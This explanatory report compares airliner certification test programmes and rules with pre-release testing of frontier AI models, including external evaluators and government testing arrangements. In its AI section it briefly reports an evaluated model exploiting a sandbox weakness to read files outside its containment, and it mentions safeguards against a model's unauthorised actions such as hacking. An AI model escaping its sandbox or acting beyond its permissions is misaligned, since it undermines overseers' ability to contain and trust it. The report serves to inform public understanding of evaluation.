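# Test duration and schedule pressure in airliner certification and frontier AI evaluation

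## How are airliners and frontier AI models tested before release?

Airliners and frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, are both tested before the public can use them. An all-new airliner typically flies thousands of test hours over a year or more, and its manufacturer may not deliver it until a government regulator has approved the design. Developers of frontier models test them and often let outside specialists test them too. Those specialists have often had between a few days and four weeks to do so. In most countries, developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model.

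Airliner and AI testing differ in who judges the results and in what happens when the work runs late, so comparing these periods can mislead by making AI testing look hasty.

### Airliners

The most important approval in aviation is the type certificate, in which a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), confirms that an aircraft design meets every applicable rule. It covers only the design. According to the textbook *Airworthiness*, nobody may operate an aircraft without a separate airworthiness certificate.

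Many airliners that the public thinks of as new are derivatives, or new versions of an approved aircraft. Boeing's 737-10 and 777-9 are both derivatives. The manufacturer certifies a derivative by amending the existing type certificate. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, a change to an approved type needs the regulator's approval before it enters operation, just as a new type does.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the American process into seven phases, two of which concern the factory rather than the design. The manufacturer first presents the project and applies for a certificate, then agrees with the FAA on the rules the aircraft must meet, known as the certification basis. If the design has features that existing rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for them. It can also grant exemptions or accept a different way of achieving the same level of safety.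 Next, the manufacturer drafts certification plans, which specify whether it will show compliance with each regulation by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. Before the tests that count toward certification begin, the FAA decides whether the proposed method is technically sound and what result it will accept.

Airliners make two kinds of test flights. Manufacturers use development flights to understand and correct their designs, and they submit results from certification flights to the regulator as proof that a design meets a rule. In the United States, a block of certification flying requires a Type Inspection Authorization from the FAA, which the agency often grants in phases.

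Before reaching that stage, an applicant must show under section 21.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) that the aircraft complies with the structural rules, that the necessary ground tests are complete and that the aircraft conforms to the design on paper. The FAA must also have a report of the applicant's own flight tests. Without that conformity to the design, a good test result might apply to a different aircraft from the one the regulator is approving.

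The manufacturer does most of this work. Section 21.20 of the same regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the applicant to show that it complies with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and certify in writing that it has complied. EASA's experts review documents and witness tests, concentrating on the areas of greatest risk rather than checking everything themselves. An airliner maker therefore tests its own product, much as an AI developer does, but it cannot decide for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

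Certification work can continue after flight tests end, as it did for the 737-7, another Boeing derivative. According to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), dated July, the company had finished the aircraft's certification flight tests but did not yet have a certificate. It still had to submit its last documents to the FAA and get final certification of a fix to the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat in rare conditions.

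### Frontier AI models

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) uses "frontier model" to mean a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the abilities of today's most advanced ones, and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American developers with a clear lead. Under this definition, a model can leave the category when newer models surpass it.

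A frontier AI model has no obvious moment when its design freezes. The developer first trains it on a very large amount of data, then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant, saving versions called checkpoints along the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them "snapshots". Anthropic also had a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Testers want such a version because refusals of dangerous requests may obscure what a model can do.

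Fable and Mythos, the two products in Anthropic's document, are one model with the same weights (the numbers that training produces) but different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos goes to vetted customers. A test result therefore applies only to one checkpoint under one set of safeguards. Anthropic took its published results from the final snapshots except where it noted otherwise. This is the closest equivalent here to the FAA's check that the test aircraft matches the design, although Anthropic did the checking itself.

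Anthropic also ran most of the tests. External evaluators, which are public or private organisations outside the developer that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, ran the rest. One of them, the research organisation METR, reported findings consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research on its own. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it.

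Some external evaluators are government bodies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. CAISI works under agreements with the companies, and this kind of access depends on their consent. For example, Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

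The results appear in a system card, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines as a technical report on how a developer built, evaluated and deployed an AI system. It is the closest public equivalent to the file that an aircraft manufacturer sends its regulator, but it tends to come out only when the model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives the same date for the model's release, so outside readers could look for gaps in the evidence only once the model was on sale. Six days later, OpenAI revised the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and expanded its account of what the tests could not establish.

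In most places, the developer decides whether to release a model, and the evaluators' findings are one input to that decision. According to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, China is an exception because its government has a veto over the AI products its citizens can use.

The United States is harder to classify. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after he signed it, however, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which made them unavailable to the public. Two weeks after that, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a limited preview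 at the government's request and waited until July for the administration to clear a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call this licensing in all but name. The description fits those two launches, but it is difficult to tell from outside how far it fits others. The administration finalised the details of its scheme in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the scheme's coverage of models as an unknown. Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so the two pieces are one person's reading of events.

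### Four measures of test duration

There are at least four ways to describe how long an aircraft or AI model was tested. Calendar time runs from the first day of testing to the last. For an external evaluator, this is the evaluation window, from first access to the end of the tests. Hours of operation are the hours that the aircraft flies or the model runs. Hours of testers' work are the hours people spend designing the tests, carrying them out and interpreting them. The fourth is the share of planned tests completed, which strictly measures progress rather than duration.

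Evaluations of the same length can differ widely in how much testing is done and how much of the plan is completed, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that two evaluators, A and B, each receive the same model for four weeks. A has three staff, who run a single copy of the model during office hours and finish all ten of their planned tests. B has twelve staff, who run fifty copies day and night and finish forty-two of their sixty planned tests.

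| Measure | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 28 days | 28 days |
| Hours of operation | 160 | 33,600 |
| Hours of testers' work | 480 | 1,920 |
| Share of planned tests completed | 100% | 70% |

A law that required four weeks of testing would treat A and B alike, even though B's model ran 210 times as long and B's staff did four times the work. A does better than B on the last line only because it planned less.

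In real aircraft programmes, too, more flight hours don't always mean that more of the certification testing is complete. By July 2026 Boeing had flown the 777-9 for more than 4,800 hours and completed half of its planned certification testing, while the 737-10 had completed 98 per cent of its certification flight testing after about 2,060 hours. Ranking the two aircraft by hours alone would wrongly put the 777-9 ahead in readiness. Development flying probably explains some of the gap, since it adds hours but doesn't count towards the percentage.

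None of the four measures means quite the same thing in both fields. The percentage of the test plan completed is informative in aviation because the regulator has agreed to the plan, so the manufacturer cannot reach 100 per cent by dropping difficult tests. An AI evaluator that draws up its own plan can cut it to fit the time available. Hours of operation differ even more. Boeing has four 777-9s in its flight test programme, so it can fly at most four at once, whereas a developer with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of a model at once and collect a year of operation in an afternoon. Only the count of testers' hours gives any indication of whether anyone had time to study what those copies did.

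### Evidence and release dates

The length of testing may matter less than whether developers delay release or cut testing when time runs short. By the usual account, aircraft manufacturers delay delivery until the evidence is complete. Frontier AI developers often set the release date first, and that date determines how much evidence they can gather.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said that it had fixed a problem in the model's safeguards. It also said that its own campaigns of external red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model even though AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. That conclusion may understate the value of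 the red-teaming, which is some evidence, though the public heard about it from the company with the most to gain from a launch. Boeing was in a comparable position with its anti-ice fix, but had to wait for certification.

In a more recent case, by contrast, safety concerns delayed a release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the company's latest model by six weeks and restricted its use by employees. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company wanted time to build stronger protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, such as hacking, and that Amodei was prepared to wait longer if progress by January fell short. However, the company chose the delay itself, and the extra weeks were for building safeguards, not for finishing tests that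 somebody else had asked for.

The contrast between aviation and AI is a hypothesis, and it could be wrong about either industry. Aircraft manufacturers also promise delivery dates, and they agree a schedule with the FAA before the tests begin. If pressure to keep to that schedule has led manufacturers to gather less evidence or the FAA to judge it less strictly, then aviation resembles AI more than its rules suggest. The contrast also depends on what AI developers usually do when the launch date arrives and the tests are unfinished. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's delay are one case each way, which is too few to show a pattern.

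## How long does airliner flight testing take, and what sets its length?

Flight testing of recent airliners has lasted from 13 months to more than eight years, counted from an aircraft's first flight to its certificate. Whether the aircraft is a new design or a derivative explains little of that range. The FAA certified the 737 MAX 8, a derivative, 13 months after it first flew, but the 737-7, a shorter aircraft from the same family, took 101 months. Among new designs, Airbus needed 16 months for its A350-900, and COMAC, China's state-owned airliner maker, needed 65 for its C919.

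| Aircraft | Kind | First flight | Certificate | Months between | Test aircraft | Test flights | Flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787-8 | New design | 15 Dec 2009 | 26 Aug 2011 | 20 | 6 | – | – |
| Airbus A350-900 | New design | 14 Jun 2013 | 30 Sep 2014 | 16 | 5 | – | over 2,600 |
| COMAC C919 | New design | 5 May 2017 | 29 Sep 2022 | 65 | 6 | – | – |
| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | Derivative | 29 Jan 2016 | 8 Mar 2017 | 13 | 4 | – | – |
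| Boeing 737-7 | Derivative | 16 Mar 2018 | 3 Aug 2026 | 101 | 1 | 441 | 686 |
| Boeing 737-10 | Derivative | 18 Jun 2021 | 20 Oct 2026 | 64 | 3 | 976 | over 2,060 |
| Boeing 777-9 | Derivative | 25 Jan 2020 | none yet | 82 so far | 4, plus production aircraft | about 1,700 | over 4,800 |

A dash marks a missing total. The 777-9's months are counted to early December 2026, but its flights and hours are Boeing's July totals. The 737-10's flights and hours come from Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026), and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) gives the date of the 737-7's first flight. The first four rows and the first flight dates of the 737-10 and 777-9 come from the general public record.

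### Hours flown per month

A long test programme can average relatively few flight hours a month. The 737-10 made its last planned certification flight in late July 2026, a little over 61 months after its first flight. Its 2,060 flight hours average about 34 a month over that period. Airbus flew the A350-900 for more than 2,600 hours in about fifteen and a half months, or roughly 168 hours a month.

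| Aircraft | Flight hours | Months | Hours per month | Hours per month per test aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A350-900 | 2,600 | 15.5 | 168 | 34 |
| 777-9 (to July 2026) | 4,800 | 78 | 62 | 15 |
| 737-10 | 2,060 | 61 | 34 | 11 |
| 737-7 | 686 | 100 | 7 | 7 |

On average, then, a single A350 test aircraft flew as much in a month as Boeing's three 737-10s did together. These averages are crude because they count every test aircraft from the first day, although the third 737-10 didn't fly until about a year into the programme. They also hide busy periods, as Boeing sometimes flew all three 737-10s on the same day. But the 737-10s made 976 flights over 61 months, or 16 a month, so each aircraft flew about once every six days on average.

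The 737-7 is the extreme case, at seven flight hours a month for more than eight years. Flight hours are a poor measure of the FAA's review, though, because little of that work needed an aircraft in the air. In its statement on the certificate, the FAA (2026) described almost a decade of review in which it required additional testing, analysis and design changes, including updates to the flight-control software and the crew alerting system. Some of these changes responded to a law that Congress passed after two 737 MAX 8s crashed. Boeing's *FAA certifies 737-7* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of pages of documentation and many hours of formal meetings.

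### What produces the hours

An airliner's test plan is a list of conditions to fly, and testing lasts as long as it takes to complete them. Each condition combines factors such as speed, altitude, weight and flap setting with a manoeuvre to perform or a failure to handle. For the 737-10, the list included braking on wet runways and maximum-energy stops, in which a heavy aircraft brakes hard from high speed. The last item, checked on the final certification flight, was whether people on board could hear the lavatory smoke detector and the cabin speakers. The check was still required even though the aircraft had already logged more than 2,000 hours.

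Some conditions are too dangerous to attempt straight away. At high speed, airflow can feed energy into a vibrating wing or tail faster than the structure can absorb it. This is called flutter, and it can break an aircraft apart within seconds. Test pilots therefore work up to the highest speeds in small steps. At each step the crew sets off a small vibration, and engineers measure how quickly it dies away and compare the result with their prediction before they let the pilots go faster. Pilots approach the limits on structural loads in the same way, by manoeuvring a little harder each time.

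An example with invented figures shows how this affects a schedule. Suppose a manufacturer wants to test six speeds at three altitudes and two weights, which makes 36 conditions. At ten minutes each, the tests take six hours. If climbing, setting up and returning to base take another six, the pilots fly for 12 hours. But if engineers need two working days to study the results at each speed before approving the next, the testing takes at least 12 working days. Adding test aircraft would barely help, because each speed depends on the results from the one below it.

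Other conditions depend on the weather. American rules for large aircraft require flights in natural icing conditions, and take-offs and landings in a crosswind of at least 20 knots. A manufacturer can send its aircraft to places where ice or strong wind is likely, but it may still have to wait. The trip adds flight hours even if the aircraft completes no required tests, and days spent waiting lengthen the schedule without adding any hours. Tests at hot, cold and high-altitude airports also involve travel, but the conditions there are easier to predict.

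Repairs lengthen flight testing by interrupting it and then requiring more tests. In the third quarter of 2024, Boeing found cracks in the 777-9's thrust links, which are part of the engine mountings. According to AirInsight (2025), an aviation consultancy, the cracks affected several test articles and interrupted certification flying until Boeing had a fix. The two 737s had a similar problem with an engine anti-ice system that overheated. Boeing had to redesign the system and test the new version on the 737-10. Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing* (2026) describes this redesign as the item that originally set the pace for certifying both aircraft.

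Not every defect has this effect. In early 2026 the engine maker GE Aerospace disclosed that a seal inside the GE9X, the 777-9's engine, was less durable than it had expected. GE redesigned the seal, but its finance chief said in September that Boeing could keep using the existing one for its current certification work while the new one went through a separate FAA approval, according to *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*, a Reuters report on KSL. A defect causes less delay when the regulator will accept results from an aircraft that still has the old part.

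### Phased permission to fly

Even an aircraft in working order may have to wait for the FAA's Type Inspection Authorizations (TIAs) before it can fly tests that count toward its certificate. The FAA grants these in five phases for the 777-9. Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's airliner business, said in Aviation Week's *Boeing Commercial CEO* (2026) that the company had to complete its submissions for each authorization and answer the FAA's questions before it could start the tests.

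The phases vary greatly in size. Phase 4A was small. Pope described Phase 4B, which the FAA approved in early June 2026, as the largest remaining part of the flying that Boeing does with the FAA. It covers avionics, stability and control, and human factors, meaning how well crews can understand and operate the aircraft. FAA staff take part in this testing. Phase 5 covers a few systems tests with the final software. The number of phases approved is another misleading measure of progress, because an aircraft could be four-fifths of the way through the phases and still have much of its testing left.

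In October 2025, Boeing moved the first 777-9 delivery to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge. AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge* attributed the delay to slow FAA authorizations rather than technical problems. This may understate Boeing's responsibility, because the FAA grants an authorization once it is satisfied with what the manufacturer has submitted, so slow officials and incomplete paperwork would produce the same delay. Boeing's published figures don't show how much each contributed.

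Flight testing can go quickly once the FAA permits it, as the 737-10 shows. In January 2026 the FAA cleared the aircraft for a second phase of flight testing, according to an unnamed source in Aviation News' *Boeing 737 MAX 10 Advances to Next FAA Flight-Test Phase* (2026). By late May, Boeing needed no more TIAs for either 737, according to its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg. The last planned certification flight followed two months later.

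Staff were another constraint. Boeing used the same flight-test team for the 737-7, 737-10 and 777-9, and Ortberg expected to move people to the 777-9 as the smaller aircraft finished. The 777-9's testing may therefore have been slow partly because staff were busy with the other two aircraft.

### Long flights over water

The last large block of test flying imitates airline service. A twin-engine airliner needs special approval to fly more than 60 minutes from an airport where it could land in an emergency. The approval and its standards are called ETOPS, for extended operations. The main worry is that an engine would fail in mid-ocean and the crew would have to fly for hours on the other one.

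Boeing expects the 777-9's ETOPS tests to resemble those conducted in late 2003 on an earlier derivative, the 777-300ER. Aviation Week reports that in those earlier tests, two aircraft made 38 flights totalling 267 hours over several weeks. The crews simulated system and engine failures, and on eight flights they shut down an engine for a prolonged period. The longest single-engine stretch lasted 6 hours and 29 minutes. One flight, from Sydney to Recife in Brazil, took 18 hours and 25 minutes.

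This kind of testing accumulates flight hours much faster than the rest of a programme. The 777-300ER's ETOPS flights averaged seven hours, against just over two for the 737-10's test flights. At the 737-10's average rate, 267 hours would have taken almost eight months. ETOPS testing is faster because a crew proving that an aircraft can cross an ocean spends most of the flight on the test itself, while a crew measuring stability may spend much of its time getting to the right altitude and speed.

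Manufacturers usually combine ETOPS flights with function and reliability testing, which simulates routine airline operations in varied conditions. Boeing built its seventh 777-9 to production standard for both kinds of testing, and Boeing's *Seventh 777-9 completes first flight* (2026) reports that the aircraft first flew in late July 2026. Flights come late in the ETOPS process, after extensive analysis, laboratory and engine tests, and a check of the maintenance programme.

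An airliner can carry passengers without ETOPS approval. Lufthansa, which hoped to be among the 777-9's first operators, said it could start on routes that didn't need the approval. Ortberg ruled out deliveries before the ETOPS work was complete, because customers wanted aircraft that could fly the long routes. The length of this part of the programme therefore depends partly on what Boeing has promised to sell.

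### The 777-9 after 4,800 hours

Development flying is the main reason the 777-9's certification testing was only half complete in July 2026. The FAA authorised little certification flying in the early years, so Boeing used the time for its own tests. AirInsight put the formal certification total at only about 107 hours when the cracked thrust links stopped the tests in 2024, four and a half years after the first flight.

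By a rough estimate, development flying makes up more than two-thirds of the 4,800 hours. Boeing's *High five* (2025), dated 5 August, reported that the test fleet had recently passed 4,000 hours. The total rose by about 800 over the next eleven months or so, or around 70 a month. If Boeing flew at that rate from January 2025, when it resumed testing, until July 2026, it added about 1,300 hours. Even if all of them counted toward certification, the formal total would be around 1,400 hours.

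The company still has to fly the official tests, but AirInsight points out that Boeing had already performed many of them on its own during those hours, which should make the official versions go more smoothly. The pilots know how the aircraft behaves, and the engineers have had years to fix problems.

The 50 per cent figure also needs some caution, because Boeing doesn't specify whether it counts tests, individual conditions or hours, and most of the difficult items may be in either the finished or the unfinished half. The figure doesn't measure approval either. Airways magazine noted that similar percentages for the 737-10 track Boeing's own progress and don't mean that the FAA has approved an equivalent share of the aircraft.

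The 737-10 received its certificate twelve weeks after it finished its certification flights. When the flights ended in July, Boeing had completed only 32 per cent of the system safety assessments, which analyse how each system could fail and what would happen if it did. It was also 60 per cent of the way through the last of its development assurance reviews, which examine how engineers designed and checked complex systems. The FAA issued the certificate on 20 October. All four members of the MAX family were then approved (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). In July, Boeing expected to deliver the first 737-10s in 2027.

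In June, Pope still expected the 777-9 to be certified by the end of the year, although FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had just suggested early 2027. By mid-September, Ortberg was telling investors that some tests could slip into 2027, according to aero.de's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). In late October, Airways reported in *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash* (2026) that certification flights were continuing and that Boeing still planned a first delivery in 2027.

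Customers' plans have been delayed further. In November, ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27* reported that Lufthansa, which had hoped to start flying the 777-9 in March, would have to wait until the second quarter of 2027. Emirates didn't expect its first until the end of 2027, according to airliners.de's *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*. In late November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* said certification was heading for another delay. In early December the 777-9 was still uncertified, almost seven years after its first flight and about six years after Boeing had once hoped to put it into service.

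### The 2,500-hour figure

Articles about aircraft certification often mention a requirement of about 2,500 flight hours. AirInsight wrote that this is typical for a new aircraft under the FAA's certification protocols. It subtracted the formal hours Boeing had already flown with the 777-9 and calculated that nearly 2,400 remained. To finish by 1 July 2026, Boeing would have had to fly 141 hours a month, about twice the rate it achieved over the following year.

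The American rules don't require a total of 2,500 flight-test hours. Section 21.35, which governs flight tests, sets a minimum only for function and reliability flying, in the low hundreds of hours. For the rest, the applicant has to show that the aircraft meets each standard, however long that takes. The FAA certified the 737-7 after 686 flight hours and the 737-10 after about 2,060. Both are derivatives, so their hours alone wouldn't disprove a 2,500-hour rule for new designs, but the regulations contain no such rule.

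The figure of 2,500 hours is a reasonable description of what some programmes have needed. The A350-900, for example, took just over 2,600. But subtracting the hours flown so far from 2,500 is a misleading way to estimate the work left, because a manufacturer that had all the required results accepted after 2,499 hours would not need to fly another hour.

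## Does aviation law set a minimum test time?

Aviation law sets a minimum test time, but it is short and covers only one kind of flying. An airliner must complete at least 150 hours of function and reliability testing, which imitates airline service, before the FAA will certify it. The minimum rises to 300 hours if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. These are hours of operation, so the law doesn't set a minimum number of days or months.

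The American rule is section 21.35 in the current eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It requires an aircraft to fly 300 hours if no certificated aircraft has used its type of engine before. The aircraft must fly those hours with a full set of engines that conform to their own type certificate. Every other aircraft the rule covers must fly 150 hours. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) sets the same two figures in *21.A.35 Flight Tests*.

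European law also had both figures until recently. EASA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024), a memorandum on aircraft that take off vertically, describes an amendment due to take effect on 1 May 2025, under which testing lasts as long as EASA finds necessary, with a minimum of 150 hours. EASA's *Proposed AMC and GM to the initial airworthiness requirements for UAS* (2024) contains draft guidance on the new wording. If adopted, it would let EASA ask for extra hours when an aircraft has novel features, such as a new kind of propulsion, up to a total of 300 hours, which was previously a minimum.

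### What the hours consist of

Function and reliability flying comes late in a programme, when the aircraft is close to its final design and has met most of the other requirements. The law requires a set number of hours for this flying, but the manufacturer also plans it by task. According to the FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2010), a typical plan specifies how many times the crew will perform each task. The tasks include take-offs, landings, instrument approaches, engine restarts in flight, night flights, and flights in rain and in hot, cold and humid air.

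European guidance in EASA's *21.A.11 Scope* adds that crews should fly a continuous schedule as though the aircraft were in service, use a range of airfields and simulate some abnormal conditions. Where the 300-hour minimum applies, crews should fly at least 150 of those hours on an aircraft built to production standard. The rest can come from other test flights if the engines and their systems are close to the final version.

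According to the EASA memorandum, manufacturers typically propose to discount the hours from those other flights by 20 to 50 per cent, because the aircraft and the flights differ from those in routine service. Suppose a manufacturer has flown 150 hours on its production-standard aircraft and wants credit for another 150 from certification and development flights. It needs about 188 hours of such flying at a 20 per cent discount, and 300 hours at 50 per cent.

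The FAA also lets some certification flying count towards the minimum, but its *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011) restricts this to flights made after the applicant has met the conditions for official testing, such as showing that the aircraft conforms to its design. Much of the 777-9's early development flying would probably not qualify.

The requirement is less certain for derivatives, because Section 21.35 refers to applicants for a type certificate and doesn't mention amendments to an existing one. The European guidance explicitly applies the 300-hour requirement to an aircraft with a new turbine engine, even when it is a change to an approved type, and the CAA's *GM 21.A.35(f)(1) Flying Time for Function and Reliability Testing* has the same text. For a derivative with an engine already in service, the equivalent guidance specifies only what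 flying may count towards 150 hours.

### The duty to stop

The American rule also requires an applicant to stop flight tests if its test pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required flight, or if the aircraft fails to comply with a requirement in a way that could make further results meaningless or further flying unduly hazardous. The applicant may not resume tests until it has corrected the problem.

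Smaller failures don't stop flight testing. In a training quiz from ARSA (2025), an American trade association for aircraft repair businesses, the correct answer is "false" for the statement that an applicant must stop if it finds any failure to comply. According to the same quiz, function and reliability testing has to provide "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft works properly, which is less than certainty.

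The FAA estimated that failures found during function and reliability testing lengthen the testing by 10 per cent on average, from 150 hours to 165. The American rule includes a paragraph on the duty to stop testing. The British rule leaves that paragraph blank, as did the European text it copies.

### Origins of the requirement

The requirement dates from 1947, when the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote American safety rules, introduced a "service test" for new aircraft. A study of accidents and maintenance problems had shown that new models often had extensive trouble in their first months of operation. The Board concluded that it could prevent some accidents by making manufacturers look for unreliable parts before certification.

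In 1950 the Board exempted aircraft weighing 6,000 pounds or less from the test. It expected people to fly them mainly for personal use, and it thought the gain in safety didn't justify the burden on manufacturers. Most small aircraft of the time had one piston engine and simple, separate systems. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2010), a failure in these systems was more likely to cause inconvenience than an accident.

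Small jets undermined that reasoning, because by 2010 an aircraft under 6,000 pounds could be more complex than some airliners of the 1960s. The FAA first addressed these jets one design at a time, proposing special conditions that would apply the 150- and 300-hour minimums to the Cirrus SF50, a small single-engine jet. The 2011 amendment then ended the exemption for all turbine-powered aeroplanes of that weight.

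The FAA's main evidence was the Eclipse EA-500, a small jet that it had certified in 2006 without requiring function and reliability testing. Operators and others filed 85 reports of service difficulties in less than ten months, and an FAA review team found that most concerned reliability rather than failure to meet the minimum standards. The agency later examined seven of the problems and judged that function and reliability testing might have revealed five, including faulty trim controls, brake trouble and moisture in the system that measures airspeed. Such testing was less likely to have revealed the autopilot's sensitivity to turbulence or an error in the software that interpreted the throttle position, because those problems appeared only under particular conditions.

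The FAA then weighed the cost of testing against the cost of the airspeed-system fault alone. Fixing that fault on 264 aircraft cost an estimated $2.5 million, and the FAA put the chance that testing would have found it at 70 per cent or slightly more. Using 70 per cent, it valued the testing at about $1.8 million, or $1.6 million after discounting for time. A 165-hour programme would have cost about $317,000, and a 330-hour one twice that.

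This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one aircraft and a fault the FAA already knew about. Eclipse voluntarily flew 200 hours of function and reliability tests, but only 100 of them before certification. The full rule would have required 300 hours because the aircraft had a new engine, so this case doesn't show whether the legal minimum would have been enough.

Cessna objected that 150 hours would be wasted on a simple, well-developed aircraft with a reliable turbine engine, and suggested basing the requirement on how many complex systems an aircraft had. The FAA accepted that complexity might be a suitable criterion but thought it would be hard to agree on what counted as complex. It kept the existing hours and extended them to more aircraft. In 2016 it rewrote the exemption, which now covers gliders and slow aeroplanes in the two certification levels for the fewest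 passengers.

### Why 150 and 300 hours?

The FAA's 2011 rule gives no reason for either number. Its cost calculation supports some function and reliability testing, but it doesn't compare 150 hours with 100 or 500. The European and British guidance explains what the flying should achieve, but not why it should take that long.

A test programme of 150 flight hours is good at finding the faults that would annoy an airline in its first few weeks, but it is likely to miss rarer ones. If a fault appears at random, once every 50 flight hours on average, there is about a 95 per cent chance that it will appear at least once during the programme. If it appears once every 1,000 hours, the chance falls to 14 per cent, and doubling the programme to 300 hours raises it only to 26 per cent.

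Flight testing cannot establish that catastrophic failures are rare enough. The usual standard for a failure that would destroy an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours. No test fleet could fly enough to demonstrate that, so manufacturers have to rely on analysis and on separate tests of each system. The 300-hour figure for new engines makes sense as extra caution, but the size of the increase looks like a round number.

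### Other minimums in hours

Engines have their own minimum test time. Section 33.87 requires a 150-hour endurance test before the FAA certifies a turbine engine, and European engine rules contain a similar test. Most engines run a six-hour sequence 25 times. Each run includes an hour of switching between take-off power and idle every five minutes, long periods at high continuous power, a series of cruise settings, and half an hour of repeated acceleration and deceleration.

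The two 150-hour requirements have different purposes. Function and reliability testing imitates ordinary service, whereas the engine test speeds up wear by running the engine at the limits of power, speed and temperature for which the manufacturer wants approval. The manufacturer then takes the engine apart and inspects it. The FAA's *Calibration Test, Endurance Test and Teardown Inspection for Turbine Engine Certification* (2006) traces the engine test to 1952. Several companies had proposed replacing the test sequence with one closer to real service. The FAA conceded that it had sometimes accepted alternatives that strayed too far from the rule, and said it would no longer do so.

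An engine that ran without stopping could finish the 25 runs in a little over six days. The law specifies what the engine does during every hour of those runs. For flight tests, Section 21.35 leaves much more of the content for the manufacturer and the FAA to agree on.

The lowest minimum is for a provisional type certificate, a temporary approval for limited uses such as crew training and demonstrations to buyers. One class of this certificate requires a prototype to have flown only 50 hours, although the applicant must also report that the aircraft has flown all the manoeuvres needed to show compliance with the flight requirements.

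### Minimum hours and hours flown

Recent airliners have flown far more than the minimum. The minimum is 150 hours for the 737-7 and 737-10, because their LEAP-1B engine was already in service on the 737 MAX 8. It is 300 hours for the 777-9, the first aircraft with the GE9X engine, and for the A350-900, the first with the Trent XWB.

| Aircraft | Minimum hours | Hours flown | Minimum as share of hours flown |
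|---|---|---|---|
| 737-7 | 150 | 686 | 22% |
| A350-900 | 300 | 2,600 | 12% |
| 737-10 | 150 | 2,060 | 7% |
| 777-9 (to July 2026) | 300 | 4,800 | 6% |

The figures for the three Boeing aircraft assume that the FAA applies section 21.35 to derivatives as it does to new designs. The percentages also do not show how much of each programme was function and reliability testing, because the totals include development flying and a manufacturer may fly more than the minimum.

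Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that the list of required demonstrations determines how long an airliner's test programme lasts. The 737-7, which flew the least, still flew more than four times its minimum. Under the eCFR's *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance*, a manufacturer must show that an airliner meets each flight requirement at every appropriate combination of weight and balance, by test or by equally accurate calculations. Boeing would have to complete these demonstrations even if there were no 150-hour minimum.

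The minimum only ensures a period of routine flying between the last engineering test and passenger service. A manufacturer must complete the hours even if the aircraft performs perfectly, and reaching 150 hours doesn't entitle the manufacturer to a certificate if the aircraft keeps breaking down.

### The five-year limit on applications

Manufacturers also face a time limit. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*, an application for a type certificate is valid for five years for transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners, and three years for most other aircraft. The FAA can approve a longer period if the applicant shows when applying that design, development and testing will require it.

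The limit matters because an aircraft normally has to meet the rules in force when its manufacturer applies. If the application expires, the manufacturer can file a new one and meet the rules in force on the new date. Or it can extend the old application and choose an earlier date for the rules, but no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate.

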